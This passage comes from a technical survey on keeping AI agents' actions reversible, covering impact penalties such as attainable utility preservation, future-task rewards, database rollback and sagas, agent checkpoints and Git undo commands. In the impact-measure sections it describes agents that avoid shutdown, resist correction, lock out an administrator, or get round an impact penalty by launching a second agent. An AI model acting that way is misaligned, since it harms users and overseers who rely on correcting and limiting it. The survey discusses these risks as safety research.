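A brief interruption can even get a larger penalty than a permanent loss. Suppose there are 30 auxiliary rewards, each worth 100 if the agent does nothing. A restart that interrupts all 30 for four steps has a penalty of 3.9% of the scale, while permanently deleting something that only one of them depends on has a penalty of 3.3%.

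Recalculating the penalty with a higher discount factor is one way to separate the two. With γ = 0.9999, the 20-step restoration reduces the archive's value by only 0.2%, while the permanent loss still reduces it by 18%. In practice, however, high discount factors make the values harder to learn. In Options, the model-free agent did best at about 0.996 and worse as γ approached 1. Low discount factors led to a large penalty just for moving around.

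The financial cost of a repair is harder to include. Suppose restoring the archive takes one step but costs £10,000. Adding an auxiliary reward for the company's bank balance doesn't capture this cost, because each Q_i is calculated as if the agent cared only about R_i. Under the archive reward, the agent would pay the £10,000, and under the bank reward, it would leave the archive deleted and keep the money, so neither value falls by the cost of the repair. Only an auxiliary reward that depends on both the archive and the money would include it.

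The choice of auxiliary rewards also determines whether AUP treats the database as more important than the welcome message. With random rewards, AUP penalises the two changes equally on average, because the four states are arranged symmetrically. It treats the database as more important only if someone includes goals that need it.

### Deleting a backup

Deleting a backup leaves the live system unchanged, but makes later mistakes harder to undo. Suppose the only auxiliary reward pays 1 for every step that begins with the live database intact. An outside fault destroys the database with probability p at each step, and restoring it from the backup takes 20 steps. If the agent deletes the backup, it can't make another. With γ = 0.99, the value of doing nothing is 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p) − pγ²¹) while the backup exists, and the value of deleting it is 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p)):

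| Chance of a fault per step | Value with backup | Value without | Penalty for deleting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.8 | 99.0 | 0.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98.2 | 91.0 | 7.2 |
| 1 in 100 | 84.7 | 50.3 | 34.5 |

The first row shows AUP's weakness. If the model contains no outside faults, deleting the backup has no penalty, because Q is calculated as if the agent will pursue the auxiliary goal perfectly from then on. A perfect agent never deletes the live database by mistake, so it never needs the backup. A real agent that makes this mistake once in 1,000 steps faces much the same risk as in the third row, but AUP would still give deleting the backup a penalty of zero.

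The large penalty comes only with the later mistake. Deleting the live database scores 18 while the backup exists and 99 once the backup is gone, and by then it is too late to avoid deleting the backup.

One way to correct this is to include the agent's own error rate, and other people's, in the model used to calculate Q. The other is to make recovery an auxiliary goal, with a reward that gives 1 for every step on which the database matches last night's version. If the database has changed since then, deleting the backup reduces the attainable value from about 81 to 0. This second method works even if nobody can estimate the chance of a fault.

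Deleting a backup does not always deserve a large penalty. If the live database is intact and the agent could copy it again at the next step, the data would be without a backup only briefly. But a new copy would not restore any older versions that the deleted backup contained.

### Rewarding future tasks

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, ask what else someone might want the agent to do afterwards in the same environment. They add a reward for being able to do it:

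r_aux(s) = β D(s) Σ_i F(i) E[γ^N_i(s)].

Each future task i is to reach a particular state. F(i) is the task's probability, E[γ^N_i(s)] is that state's reachability from s, and β sets the weight on future tasks. D(s) is 1 when the current task ends and 1 − γ before then. If the only future task is to return to the starting state, the formula rewards reversibility. Krakovna and colleagues instead make every possible state equally likely to be the goal, so the agent still has a reason to limit the damage when its current task requires an irreversible step.

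In a puzzle with two boxes and two coins, collecting a coin permanently changes the state, so an agent rewarded only for reversibility lost that reward whatever it did. It caused two side effects per episode by leaving boxes in positions it couldn't undo. The future-task agent caused none. With three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory, and an agent using a neural-network approximation still caused about one side effect per episode.

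Rewarding future tasks also gives the agent a reason to interfere in the Sushi example, because some future task might need the food. Krakovna and colleagues prevent this by imagining a second agent that starts from the state the world would be in if the first had done nothing. The first agent gets credit for a task only when both agents have reached the task's goal. When all outcomes are predictable, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

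Their baseline starts at the beginning of the task, unlike AUP's stepwise baseline. They defend this choice with the example of an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. AUP's rollout predicts this and penalises the agent for opening the door. Once the door is open, however, AUP's baseline includes the broken vase, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door. Under the same baseline, an office agent that opens a firewall port to install a program would have no reason to close it afterwards.

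A starting-state baseline encourages the agent to close the door, but can also encourage it to undo the task itself. Krakovna and colleagues propose preventing this by rewarding the agent for as long as the task remains complete. Lindner and colleagues object that not every task has a clear end state, and that continuing rewards give the agent a reason to avoid shutdown. They suggest using a causal model to separate the effects that are the point of the task from those that merely help to complete it, so that the agent could undo only the latter. For example, an agent that books a flight would keep the booking but cancel the temporary hold it had placed on another seat.

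Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, gave future options a more principled weight. Suppose that at each step there is a probability p that the agent learns what its designer really wants. Until then, its best policy maximises

(1 − p) × average reward + p × average attainable utility,

with both averages taken over the possible true goals and a discount factor of (1 − p)γ. If corrections come after 100 steps on average, p is 0.01. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between 0 and 1, losing all future value then costs up to 1 per step, as much as the largest task reward. This fits users who change their instructions partway through a task. But it rewards the agent for gaining options, and Turner and colleagues warn that an agent might use them to prevent correction.

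### Criticisms and replies

These measures, often called impact measures, capture the size of a change more easily than its harm. Lindner and colleagues imagine an agent that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. The agent would choose a process that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a larger mass of harmless oxygen. They acknowledge that AUP can avoid this if the auxiliary rewards reflect what people value. But then the designers must specify those values correctly, which is the problem the designers wanted to avoid.

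In *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, an online discussion Turner started in 2019, Krakovna raised a related concern that random reward functions in the real world would mostly depend on things like the positions of air molecules. For a software agent, the equivalent might be temporary files and timestamps. Krakovna suggested choosing auxiliary rewards that cover a broad sample of what people care about, which could still be easier than specifying all human values. Krakovna also thought that options could still exist in a chaotic world where no exact state ever returns. For example, a reward for having vases becomes harder to earn when one breaks, wherever the air molecules are.

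In the same discussion, Rohin Shah argues that it is hard for a measure to be independent of human values, prevent every catastrophe and still let the agent do useful work. In one SafeLife task, AUP with its default settings kept 98% of the ordinary agent's reward with just over half of its side effects, which is partial evidence against this. But that is far from preventing every catastrophe, and when Turner and colleagues increased the penalty enough, the agent stopped moving. They had suggested in 2019 that a designer could start with a high λ and lower it until the agent becomes useful. Lindner and colleagues reply that a single reduction might take the agent from doing nothing to doing damage.

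*Four ways an impact measure could help alignment* argues that some critics expect too much of the method. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact, not to reliably prevent it from seeking power.

Even as a limit on impact, AUP has a gap when agents can start other agents. Doing nothing always has a penalty of zero, so once a second agent is running, the first can wait while it does the work. The first agent is penalized for the launch only if the launch changes what it could attain itself. Other people's loss of options likewise counts only if it changes what the agent could attain. *Be Considerate* (2021) notes that the future-task reward also depends on the agent's own ability to complete tasks. An agent could therefore lock an administrator out of an account without losing any of that reward, provided it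 kept its own access.

### Language-model agents

*AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) argues that impact measures are hard to apply to advanced agents because the measures require observable states. An agent on a company network, for example, usually can't see who relies on a file. In 2019, Turner and colleagues speculated that a few auxiliary rewards related to the agent's work might be enough in such settings, but their SafeLife paper didn't test this.

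Tests of language-model agents often simulate the consequences instead. *Small agents should know what their tools do* describes ToolEmu, a 2024 system in which a language model simulates the real tools so that risky actions do no harm. Such a simulator could also generate AUP's rollouts, but AUP would not penalize an effect that the simulator failed to predict.

*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (2025) uses a related measure, empowerment, which doesn't require a list of goals. Empowerment is the amount of control an agent's actions give it over future states, and the paper estimates it from records of agents' behaviour. It is useful for tracking capability but less useful for detecting losses because, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, it stays the same if an agent loses access to one state and gains access to another. An agent that destroyed an archive and acquired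 an equally flexible new tool could therefore be as empowered as before.

*HarvestBench* (2026), which cites attainable utility among its predecessors, measures what language-model agents will give up to avoid harm. It shows a model an animal in its path and what the model must give up to avoid it, then records whether the model avoids the animal. Every model tested drove over wild animals more often than farm animals. A similar test could offer an agent a permanent deletion and a reversible one that requires giving up more, then measure how much the agent will give up before it chooses the permanent one.

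## Rollback and compensation in databases

Reachability and attainable utility estimate what an agent would lose by acting. For changes made within a transaction, database software guarantees an exact undo, but only until the transaction commits. After that, correcting a mistake requires new actions, which usually take more effort and achieve less than a rollback. An agent that updates customer records or places orders commits transactions many times a day.

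### Protected and real actions

*The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) sorts actions by what has to happen if someone abandons the work halfway. Jim Gray was then at Tandem Computers and later won the Turing Award for his work on databases.

| Class | If the work stops halfway | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | Nobody needs to undo it | Writing to a temporary file |
| Protected | The system can undo it, and must | Changing a database record |
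| Real | Nobody can undo it | Dispensing cash from a machine |

Whether an action is "protected" depends more on the system around it than on the action itself. Changing a price in a database is protected because the database saves the old price. Changing the same price in an ordinary text file fits none of the classes well, since someone may need to undo it but nothing has saved the old text. Many file edits by agents are like this.

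### How a log makes rollback exact

A transaction is a group of actions that the database treats as a single unit. If it commits, all of its changes become permanent. If it aborts, the database undoes them all, which engineers call a rollback.

Suppose a bank moves £100 from account A to account B and charges A a £1 fee. For each change, the database adds an entry to its log:

| Log entry | Account | Old value | New value |
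|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | £500 | £400 |
| 2 | B | £200 | £300 |
| 3 | A | £400 | £399 |

If the transaction aborts now, the database undoes the entries in reverse order. Entry 3 returns A to £400, entry 2 returns B to £200, and entry 1 returns A to £500. The order matters because A appears twice. In forward order, the database would set A to £500 and then to £400, leaving the customer £100 short.

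Each log entry must also reach permanent storage before the change it describes. Otherwise the power could fail when the disk contains A's new balance of £400 but no record of the £500. Lindsay, in *Jim Gray at IBM*, credits Gray with defining this rule, which is called write-ahead logging. The transaction commits when a single further entry, the commit record, reaches permanent storage, so it is never half committed.

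The standard algorithm for recovering from a crash is ARIES, which IBM researchers published in 1992. It first repeats the logged changes to restore the database to its state at the time of the crash, then undoes the transactions that have no commit record. It also logs each undo step, so if the database crashes again during the rollback, it can resume without undoing anything twice.

That precaution matters more for some log entries than for others. Setting A to £500 twice has the same effect as setting it once, but adding £100 back twice leaves A £100 too high. Gray therefore suggests attaching version numbers to the data, so that an undo step changes nothing if it has already run.

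Rollback is guaranteed only for protected data. Gray illustrates this with Theseus, who killed the Minotaur and then followed a thread back out of the Labyrinth. The thread was a log that let him undo his walk in, but not the Minotaur's death, because the Minotaur was not protected.

### What exactness costs other people

Rollback also depends on preventing others from accessing the changed data. Suppose a transaction adds £100 to an account that contains £500, and somebody else deposits £50 before the first transaction aborts. Restoring the old value of £500 would erase the £50 deposit. Waghmare and Sufi saw the same kind of loss when they restored saved copies of files that other people had since edited.

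Databases usually use locks to keep a rollback from erasing later work. When one transaction changes an account balance, other transactions can't read or change the new balance until the first one commits or aborts. They have to wait even when nothing goes wrong.

This is a small burden for short transactions. In 1981, according to Gray, the largest airlines and banks had about 10,000 terminals but only about 100 transactions running at any instant, each lasting a second or two. But an agent that compares hotels for an hour while holding a lock on the last room would prevent anyone else from booking it during that time. When transactions last longer, more of them also run at once, and the frequency of deadlocks, in which transactions wait for each other indefinitely, rises with the square of that number. Going from 100 to 10,000 concurrent transactions would therefore make deadlocks 10,000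 times as frequent.

A database can avoid the wait by logging the amount of a change instead of the old value. To undo the £100 deposit, it subtracts £100, which leaves £550 and keeps the other person's £50. This works because additions and subtractions give the same total in any order. Gray remarked that nobody knew how far the method would generalise. It fails, for instance, if the bank pays interest between the deposit and its removal.

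### Holding back what nobody can undo

A lock is no help with banknotes that have already left the machine. For real actions, Gray's solution is to wait:

1. The bank's system logs the withdrawal, and with it an instruction to dispense the cash.
2. The transaction commits.
3. The system sends the instruction to the cash machine.

If the transaction aborts before step 2, no money has come out. If the power fails between steps 2 and 3, the system finds the instruction in the log when it restarts and sends it. Each instruction has a number so that the machine can discard repeats.

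This still leaves a narrow gap. If the machine dispenses the notes but fails before recording the number, the records alone can't show whether the customer got the money, and somebody has to count the cash.

An agent can treat email the same way, by keeping messages in an outbox until it has finished and checked the whole task. Deleting an unsent message is an exact undo and takes almost no effort, but holding messages delays them all. Some messages have to be sent during the task, such as a request for a supplier's quotation that the agent needs before it can continue.

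### After the commit

Once a transaction commits, the database releases its locks and anyone can build on the new values. The old values may remain in the log for some time, but the usual difficulty is that restoring them would also undo work others have since built on the new ones.

Correcting a mistake in a committed transaction takes another transaction. If an employer has paid someone too little, it makes a second payment for the difference. Gray calls this a compensating transaction and compares it to bookkeeping, where accountants leave the old entry unaltered and add a new one to correct it.

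Lindsay extends the idea to real actions, joking that the compensation for firing a missile could be to "debit quantity on hand and send apologies". A computer could carry out both steps perfectly, but they would do little to satisfy the people affected.

When a change commits can greatly affect how hard a mistake is to undo. Suppose an agent changes 300 customer records through 300 tool calls, each of which commits at once, and the user then notices that every change is wrong. There is no longer a transaction to abort, so someone has to prepare 300 corrections and check each record for later work. If the agent had made all the changes in one transaction, and the user had noticed the mistake before it committed, a single command would have undone everything. But the transaction would have kept all 300 records locked until the user finished reviewing them.

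### Sagas

In *Sagas*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) proposed a compromise for long tasks. A saga is a sequence of shorter transactions, and other transactions can run between them. The database guarantees that either the whole sequence finishes or compensating transactions make up for the part that ran.

Take an agent that is booking a trip, with invented prices:

| Step | Result | Saved for recovery | Cancellation fee |
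|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Book a flight | Succeeds | "Cancel flight booking F12" | £40 |
| 2. Book a hotel | Succeeds | "Cancel hotel booking H7" | £30 |
| 3. Rent a car | Fails, no cars left | Nothing | None |

Gray had already described the third column in 1981, also for a travel agent. In his design, each step returns the name and details of the transaction that would compensate for it, and these go into a log the user can read.

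Step 3 changed nothing, so it needs no compensation. The software cancels the hotel and then the flight. The traveller has paid £70 and has no trip, although every part of the saga worked as designed. arc42's *Saga pattern*, a reference page for software architects, notes that audit records and anything others have already observed remain after compensation. While the agent held the last hotel room, for example, another traveller may have seen that the hotel was full and gone elsewhere.

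Sagas normally run compensations in reverse order, as rollbacks do, because a later step may depend on an earlier one. For example, the hotel might have given a discount to people with a flight booking. When the bookings are independent, deadlines can matter more than reverse order. If the flight's cancellation fee will rise to £250 in ten minutes and the hotel's will stay the same until tomorrow, the agent should cancel the flight first.

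A system can also respond to a failed step without cancelling the earlier ones. Amazon Web Services' guidance, *Saga patterns*, distinguishes backward recovery, which compensates, from forward recovery, which retries and continues. In *Global Scheduling for Flexible Transactions in Heterogeneous Distributed Database Systems*, Zhang, Nodine and Bhargava (2001) add the option of listing acceptable substitutes in advance. In their travel example, the customer prefers a rental car but will accept a seat in a limousine. If the limousine costs £20 more than the car, taking it is much better than paying £70 to cancel everything.

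### When a compensation fails

The theory of sagas depends on compensations succeeding. Zhang and colleagues state the usual assumption that a compensating transaction will eventually commit if the system keeps retrying it. Neither a user nor the software may abandon the compensation before it commits, because that would leave the saga neither finished nor undone.

Retrying works well for short interruptions, as long as repeating the request is harmless. Suppose the agent asks the hotel's website to cancel H7 and the connection drops before a reply arrives, so the agent can't tell whether the cancellation went through. It can safely ask again, because a booking can only be cancelled once. But if the agent repeats a request for a £200 refund, the shop could refund the money twice, unless both requests carry the same number and the shop's software discards the repeat.

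Retrying a failed compensation doesn't ensure that it succeeds before a deadline. If a hotel charges £30 for cancelling before six o'clock and the full £200 afterwards, and its website is down from five until seven, the retries eventually succeed but the cancellation costs £200. A log that records only "cancelled" doesn't show the difference. An agent that monitored the recovery window might have phoned the hotel at half past five to cancel for £30.

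Some compensations never succeed, for example because the airline has gone out of business. For these, Gray's last resort is a program that sends a person the message "Help, I can't handle this". Gray admitted this might not seem very satisfying, but thought it better than the manual process of the time, because the system would at least have kept track of what it had done and what remained to undo. Someone who has to finish cancelling a trip mostly needs that record and the deadlines.

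### When someone has already used the wrong value

A saga makes its intermediate results visible, so others may act on them before the compensation runs. *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions* (Korth, Levy and Silberschatz, 1990) models what counts as correct compensation in such cases. Compensation in this model ranges from ordinary undo to application-specific programs.

Let T be the mistaken transaction, D the later transactions that used its results, and C the compensation. Starting from a state s, the strictest condition is

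C(D(T(s))) = D(s).

The left side is the result of the mistake T, then the later work, then the compensation. The right side is the result of the later work alone. When the two are equal, the compensation has removed every effect of T on the database, including indirect ones, and kept the later work.

A simple test is sufficient when the transactions run one after another. First, C must exactly undo T if nothing happens in between, so C(T(s)) = s. Second, C and D must commute, meaning that they give the same result in either order. C can then move next to T and cancel it:

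C(D(T(s))) = D(C(T(s))) = D(s).

Now apply this to a bank balance. An account contains £500, and an agent deposits £100 in it by mistake. Another transaction uses the balance of £600, and then the bank corrects the mistake by subtracting £100. The outcome depends on what the other transaction did (the figures are illustrative):

| Transaction in between | Final state after the correction | Without the mistake |
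|---|---|---|
| Deposits £50 | £550 | £550 |
| Pays 1% interest | £506 | £505 |
| Approves an overdraft if the balance is at least £600 | £500, approved | £500, refused |
| Withdraws £550 if the balance allows | £50 overdrawn | £500, withdrawal refused |

Only the first row meets the strict condition. In the third, the customer has an overdraft that the bank would otherwise have refused, even though the balance is exactly right again. Someone who checked only the balance would wrongly conclude that the undo was exact.

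Korth and colleagues' approach also allows weaker conditions, since many businesses could accept the outcome in the second row. The final state doesn't have to equal D(s), but it must stand in some stated relation to it. For example, any rule that holds in D(s) might also have to hold after the compensation. If the rule is that no balance may fall below zero, the first three rows pass and the fourth fails. If the bank adds a rule that every approved overdraft must be based on a true balance of at least £600, the third row fails too. The result depends on which rules someone has written down, much as it depends on what they included in the state boundary.

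The fourth row explains why Zhang and colleagues treat withdrawals and deposits differently. A bank can always compensate for a mistaken withdrawal by paying the money back, but reversing a mistaken deposit may break the rule against negative balances if someone has already spent the money. They note that both would be compensatable if the system allowed only commuting transactions between the original transaction and its compensation. An independent bank won't accept that restriction to support another party's saga.

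A better compensation can sometimes also repair the indirect effects. To correct for the interest payment, the bank should subtract £101 instead of £100. Calculating that amount requires a record that the interest calculation used the wrong balance, so the log must include what each transaction read. An ordinary undo log contains only the changes. Gray mentions an early proposal to track all such dependencies and pass corrections along them automatically, but reports that Graham Wood showed the amount of dependency information grows exponentially.

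Some effects cannot be repaired but are still acceptable to the organisation that runs the database. Suppose a flight has 100 seats and 95 are taken. An agent reserves the last five by mistake, the airline turns away a family of three, and the agent then cancels. The flight is back to 95 passengers and no rule is broken. Without the mistake it would have had 98, a difference the airline might accept but the family probably would not.

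### Putting the irreversible step late

If one step of a task is irreversible, the order of the steps can limit the damage. Mehrotra, Rastogi and colleagues (1992), in *A transaction model for multidatabase systems*, combined compensation and retrying as methods of recovery. Zhang and colleagues use three classes:

- A compensatable step is one whose effects another transaction can make up for after it commits, such as a hotel booking that allows cancellation.
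- A retriable step is certain to succeed after a finite number of attempts, such as a deposit into an account with no upper limit.
- A pivot is neither. Their example is a non-refundable plane ticket, which the airline won't take back and which may never become available.

Compensatable steps should commit first, then the pivot, then the retriable steps. If a step fails before the pivot, the system compensates for the committed steps and stops. After the pivot, the system can no longer go back, so every remaining step must be guaranteed to succeed eventually. Microsoft's guidance on sagas calls the pivot the point of no return and says the steps after it should be idempotent, meaning repeating them does no harm.

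For the trip, suppose the traveller now wants a non-refundable ticket for £250. Cancelling the car is free and cancelling the hotel costs £30. If a step fails and the traveller gives up, the loss depends on the order:

| Step that fails | Car, hotel, ticket | Ticket, car, hotel |
|---|---|---|
| First | £0 | £0 |
| Second | £0 | £250 |
| Third | £30 | £250 |

Sending the traveller the itinerary belongs at the end, because the agent can repeat it until it works.

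The rule limits the worst loss, but it doesn't always give the lowest average loss. Suppose the trip needs no car, the ticket is sold out half the time, and the hotel is full one time in ten. Booking the hotel first loses £30 in 45% of cases, or £13.50 on average. Buying the ticket first loses £250 in 5% of cases, or £12.50 on average. Most travellers would rather risk £30 than £250, but someone who books thousands of trips might reasonably buy the ticket first.

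These classes also ignore how much recovery costs. A hotel booking counts as compensatable even if the hotel keeps 90% of the price on cancellation, so the rule lets an agent make that booking with no more caution than one it can cancel for free.

A plan with two pivots has no safe order. If the traveller wants a non-refundable flight and a non-refundable concert ticket, the second may be unavailable by the time the agent has bought the first. The agent can look for a refundable version of one of them, or for a substitute that is certain to be available. If it finds neither, it should ask the traveller to accept the risk before it buys the flight or the concert ticket.

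Ordering the steps is harder for an agent than for the designer of a saga, who knows them all in advance. An agent often decides on its next step only after seeing the result of the last one, so it can't order the whole sequence beforehand. It can still delay a pivot until, as far as it can tell, no other steps that might fail remain.

### Why restoring an agent doesn't restore the world

A program that runs an agent may save checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's context, plan and variables, so that it can resume after a crash. Restoring a checkpoint, like rewinding a chat, leaves the world state alone, and it can lead the agent to repeat a purchase:

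1. The agent books the flight, and the program saves a checkpoint.
2. The agent books a hotel room.
3. The program crashes and restarts from the checkpoint.
4. The restored context contains a flight but no hotel, so the agent books a room.

The traveller now has two rooms. Nothing went wrong with the checkpoint, which restored the agent exactly.

Gray proposed save points for long transactions. A restart returns both the program and its data to a save point, so the two still match. An agent's program can't restore a hotel's records this way, because they are in the hotel's own system and other guests are using them.

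The usual remedy is to keep a separate log that survives when the agent goes back to a checkpoint. The program records each call before making it, and the result afterwards. If it finds a call with no result when it restarts, it checks the hotel's system for the booking. Numbering the requests also helps, because the hotel's software can then discard repeats. However, a restored agent that uses a language model may choose a different hotel or different dates. If the new request has the same number as the old one, the hotel's software may discard it as a repeat and return the original confirmation, and the agent may then give the traveller the wrong dates. It is safer to look up earlier bookings before the agent starts planning again.

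The opposite mismatch can also occur. If an administrator restores a database to its state before an order, but the agent's context still contains the confirmation, the agent may tell the customer that the parcel is on its way. The agent needs to recheck the records after any recovery.

### Showing users what a rollback will leave behind

*Task-State Governance* builds these distinctions into TaskVM, a prototype for agents that work through the screens of ordinary applications. TaskVM cannot roll those applications back, so when a user asks for a rollback, it works out a recovery for each action the agent has completed. For a reversible action, such as ticking a box on an unsent form, it performs the opposite action on the screen. For a compensatable one, it might send a cancellation message. It locks and labels irreversible items. Before the recovery starts, a preview shows which steps the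 rollback would restore and which effects it can't compensate for automatically.

TaskVM also deals with instructions that change while the agent is working. Each time the user pauses the agent and revises the task, a counter goes up by one. TaskVM discards any proposed action that the model began planning under an earlier number. This has no effect on actions that have already started.

The researchers compared TaskVM with two simpler agents on 36 tasks in simulated applications, using the same OpenAI model throughout. A task counted as a pass only if it met every applicable check, including leaving protected records alone:

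| System | Tasks passed | Restored the earlier state when asked | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| TaskVM | 21 of 36 | 4 of 6 | 554 seconds |
| Agent acting directly | 18 of 36 | 0 of 3 | 250 seconds |
| Agent that plans first | 17 of 36 | 0 of 5 | 186 seconds |

A lead of three or four tasks out of 36 is small, and TaskVM took more than twice as long. The other two agents had no restore command, so the more striking difference in restoring earlier states shows only that an agent without a recovery mechanism doesn't improvise one, at least in these few trials. Even with the mechanism, TaskVM failed two of six attempts. In a separate set of 18 harder tests, it passed 17 and failed one rollback.

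A study with 37 people examined how users experienced the preview and the other controls. Each participant supervised an agent through TaskVM and through an ordinary chat window, watching recordings of the same agent behaviour in both. They rated their control over recovery at 5.56 out of 7 with TaskVM and 4.63 with chat. With TaskVM, 11 people used rollback a total of 17 times, including 13 times when the task hadn't called for it. With chat, two people used it a total of four times.

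However, feeling in control did not mean recovering better, since the participants' own interventions had succeeded 18 times out of 35 with each interface by the end of the task. Participants also trusted the agent more with TaskVM, although the agent's recorded behaviour was identical with both interfaces. They may have understood the situation better with TaskVM. When asked what the agent had changed, they got everything right 57% of the time with TaskVM and 45% with chat, though their average confidence in their answers was almost the same (70% and 71%). There were only about 20 sets of answers for each interface, so the difference could easily be chance.

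Fourteen of the participants came back to try TaskVM with a live model and their own tasks. Two of them asked for automatic checkpoints before steps likely to fail. These would help with the agent's own state and with any application where TaskVM can reverse the action. For a booking or a payment, a warning before the step would be more useful, since restoring a checkpoint can't bring the money back.

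TaskVM also judges success by what is on the screen. A separate model checks fresh screenshots, so the agent's own report is not enough to close a task. But a booking page marked "cancelled" doesn't prove that the airline has processed the refund. The traveller may have to wait a week and check a bank statement to find out whether the compensation worked.

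## Version control and partial recovery

A database can usually roll back a change only before committing it. In version control software such as Git, committing makes later recovery possible, because Git keeps each committed version when it records the next one. An agent that writes code can therefore undo many of its mistakes weeks after making them. But some of the Git commands for undoing mistakes also discard other people's work.

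### Undoing a commit

A Git commit records the contents of a project's files at one moment and links to the commit before it. Suppose the code for an online shop has three commits:

- A sets the sales tax rate to 20%.
- B changes the rate to 2%. An agent made this commit by mistake.
- C adds a page about delivery. A colleague wrote it.

A branch is a label that points to the latest commit in a line of work. Here the branch "main" points to C. The main undo commands have these results:

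| Command | Tax rate in the files | Delivery page | Commits on main |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revert B | 20% | present | A, B, C, D |
| Soft reset to A | 2% | present | A |
| Hard reset to A | 20% | missing | A |
| Hard reset to A, then back to C using the reflog | 2% | present | A, B, C |

To revert B, Git works out what B changed and records a new commit, D, that changes it back. This is an exact undo if the state boundary covers only the tax rate. If the boundary also covers the commit history, the revert is compensation, because B and D both stay in the log, like the corrected entries in Gray's account books. If someone has changed the same line since B, Git stops and leaves the conflict for a person or the agent to resolve.

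Reverting a merge, which combines two branches, has a less obvious lasting effect. It restores the files, but the original merge stays in the history and affects what later merges do. Suppose a team merges a half-finished payments branch into main, reverts the merge, finishes the branch and merges it again. According to Git's manual, the second merge brings in only the changes made after the first, so main gets the second half of the payments code without the first half.

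A reset moves the branch label back to an earlier commit. A soft reset leaves the files alone, so the tax rate is still 2%, and the agent can correct it and commit again. A hard reset also returns the files to their state at A, which removes the colleague's page along with the agent's mistake and discards any uncommitted edits. Git's safer "keep" mode cancels the reset if it would overwrite such edits.

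### Finding lost commits

After a hard reset, B and C are no longer on main, but Git hasn't deleted them. Each copy of a project has a reflog, a list of the commits its user has worked from. The user can look up C there and point a branch at it again.

In the example in Git's *Maintenance and Data Recovery*, a hard reset drops the last two of five commits. The reflog still lists the newer one, and creating a branch at that commit brings both back. Even after someone deletes that branch and the reflog, another command finds the commit by listing every stored object that nothing else points to.

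The reflog can be used to recover a lost commit only for a limited time. Git keeps a commit as long as the reflog lists it, and by default, entries for commits no longer on the branch expire after 30 days. The next clean-up can then delete the commit if it is more than two weeks old. Git normally starts a clean-up automatically only when a project has about 6,700 loose objects (separately stored pieces of data) or more than 50 bundles of them. A lost commit may therefore survive for years in a quiet project, but disappear soon after the 30 days in one where agents commit hundreds of times a day.

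The window can also be much shorter. Git stores the reflog only in the local copy of the project. If an agent works in a container that the system deletes after each task, any commits that exist only there disappear within minutes, along with the reflog someone could have used to find them.

Uncommitted edits have less protection. If someone had been halfway through rewriting the delivery page, a hard reset would discard the new text, and the reflog would have no entry for it. An agent can avoid this loss by committing everything to a spare branch before resetting, which takes about a second.

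### When others have copied the branch

Teams usually share a branch through a server, pushing their own commits to it and pulling other people's. Git normally rejects a push that would drop commits from the server's branch. After resetting main to A, the agent would therefore have to force the push, which would remove B and C from the shared branch. Git's documentation warns that forcing a push can lose other people's work.

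The force-push may not remove B for long. The colleague's copy still contains A, B and C. When the colleague next pushes, Git accepts B and C as ordinary additions to A, and the 2% tax rate is back on the server. A revert avoids this because D is an ordinary addition, which everyone else receives the next time they pull. Reverting is therefore usually better for a branch that others have copied, even though it leaves the mistake in the history.

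If the history must change, a safer option called "force-with-lease" overwrites the server's branch only if that branch still points to an expected commit, which by default is the last one downloaded from the server. Some editors download updates in the background, so the check can pass even though nobody has looked at the newest commits. An agent can prevent this by naming the commit it has reviewed.

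### Restoring a file after someone else edits it

Restoring a saved copy of an ordinary file can erase later work too, but there are more careful methods. In their file trials, Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of undoing an agent's edit:

- *Whole copy* puts back the copy saved before the edit, whatever has happened since.
- *Guarded copy* does so only if nobody has changed the file since the edit.
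- *Three-way merge* compares the file as it was before the agent's edit, as it was just after, and as it is now. If only the agent has changed a passage, the merge restores the old text. If only someone else has, it keeps the new text. If both have, it leaves the file for a person to sort out.

They tried each method in four situations, with four versions of the test file that differed in their characters and line endings. This gave 48 observations:

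| Situation | Whole copy | Guarded copy | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No later edit | restores the file | restores the file | restores the file |
| Later edit to another paragraph | erases the later edit | leaves the file alone | removes the agent's edit, keeps the later one |
| Later edit to the same line | erases the later edit | leaves the file alone | leaves the file alone |
| No saved copy | agent's edit does not go ahead | agent's edit does not go ahead | agent's edit does not go ahead |

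All four versions of the file gave the same result in every cell, so this is closer to a dozen findings than 48. In the last row, there was nothing to recover. The later edits came strictly after the agent's, so the trials don't cover two people saving the file at the same moment or someone saving it during the recovery.

When the edits were in separate paragraphs, the merge produced the file that would have existed if the agent had never made its mistake. But this kind of merge compares only text, so it can miss later edits that relied on the mistake. Suppose an agent changes the tax rate in a price guide from 20% to 2%, and a colleague then writes in another paragraph that a £100 coat costs £102 with tax. The merge would restore the 20% rate but keep the £102, which should now be £120.

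Leaving the file alone protects the later edit but leaves the mistake in place. That is fine for a draft that nobody will read until Monday, but if the shop uses the file to calculate its prices, customers pay the wrong tax until someone resolves the conflict.

### Git and SQLite trials

Waghmare and Sufi also ran six tools for Git and SQLite in 16 situations, using two versions of the text in each, for a total of 32 observations. A complete second run produced the same results.

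A soft reset exactly undid an agent's ordinary commit, but not a commit that completed a merge. During a merge, Git keeps markers recording that the merge is in progress and which commit is being merged. The soft reset restored the branch, the staged changes (those lined up for the next commit) and the files, but not these markers. Anyone who then committed again would get the right files, but Git would record an ordinary commit instead of a merge. A later merge of the same branch could then raise conflicts that someone had already resolved.

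The worst result came from an instruction to undo "the last commit". A colleague had made a commit after the agent's, so the reset removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's in place. The colleague's work survived only because the file was still on disk. When a guard checked first which commit was the latest, it stopped the reset and kept the colleague's commit. An agent can avoid the problem by recording the identifier of its own commit and reverting that one, wherever it is in the history.

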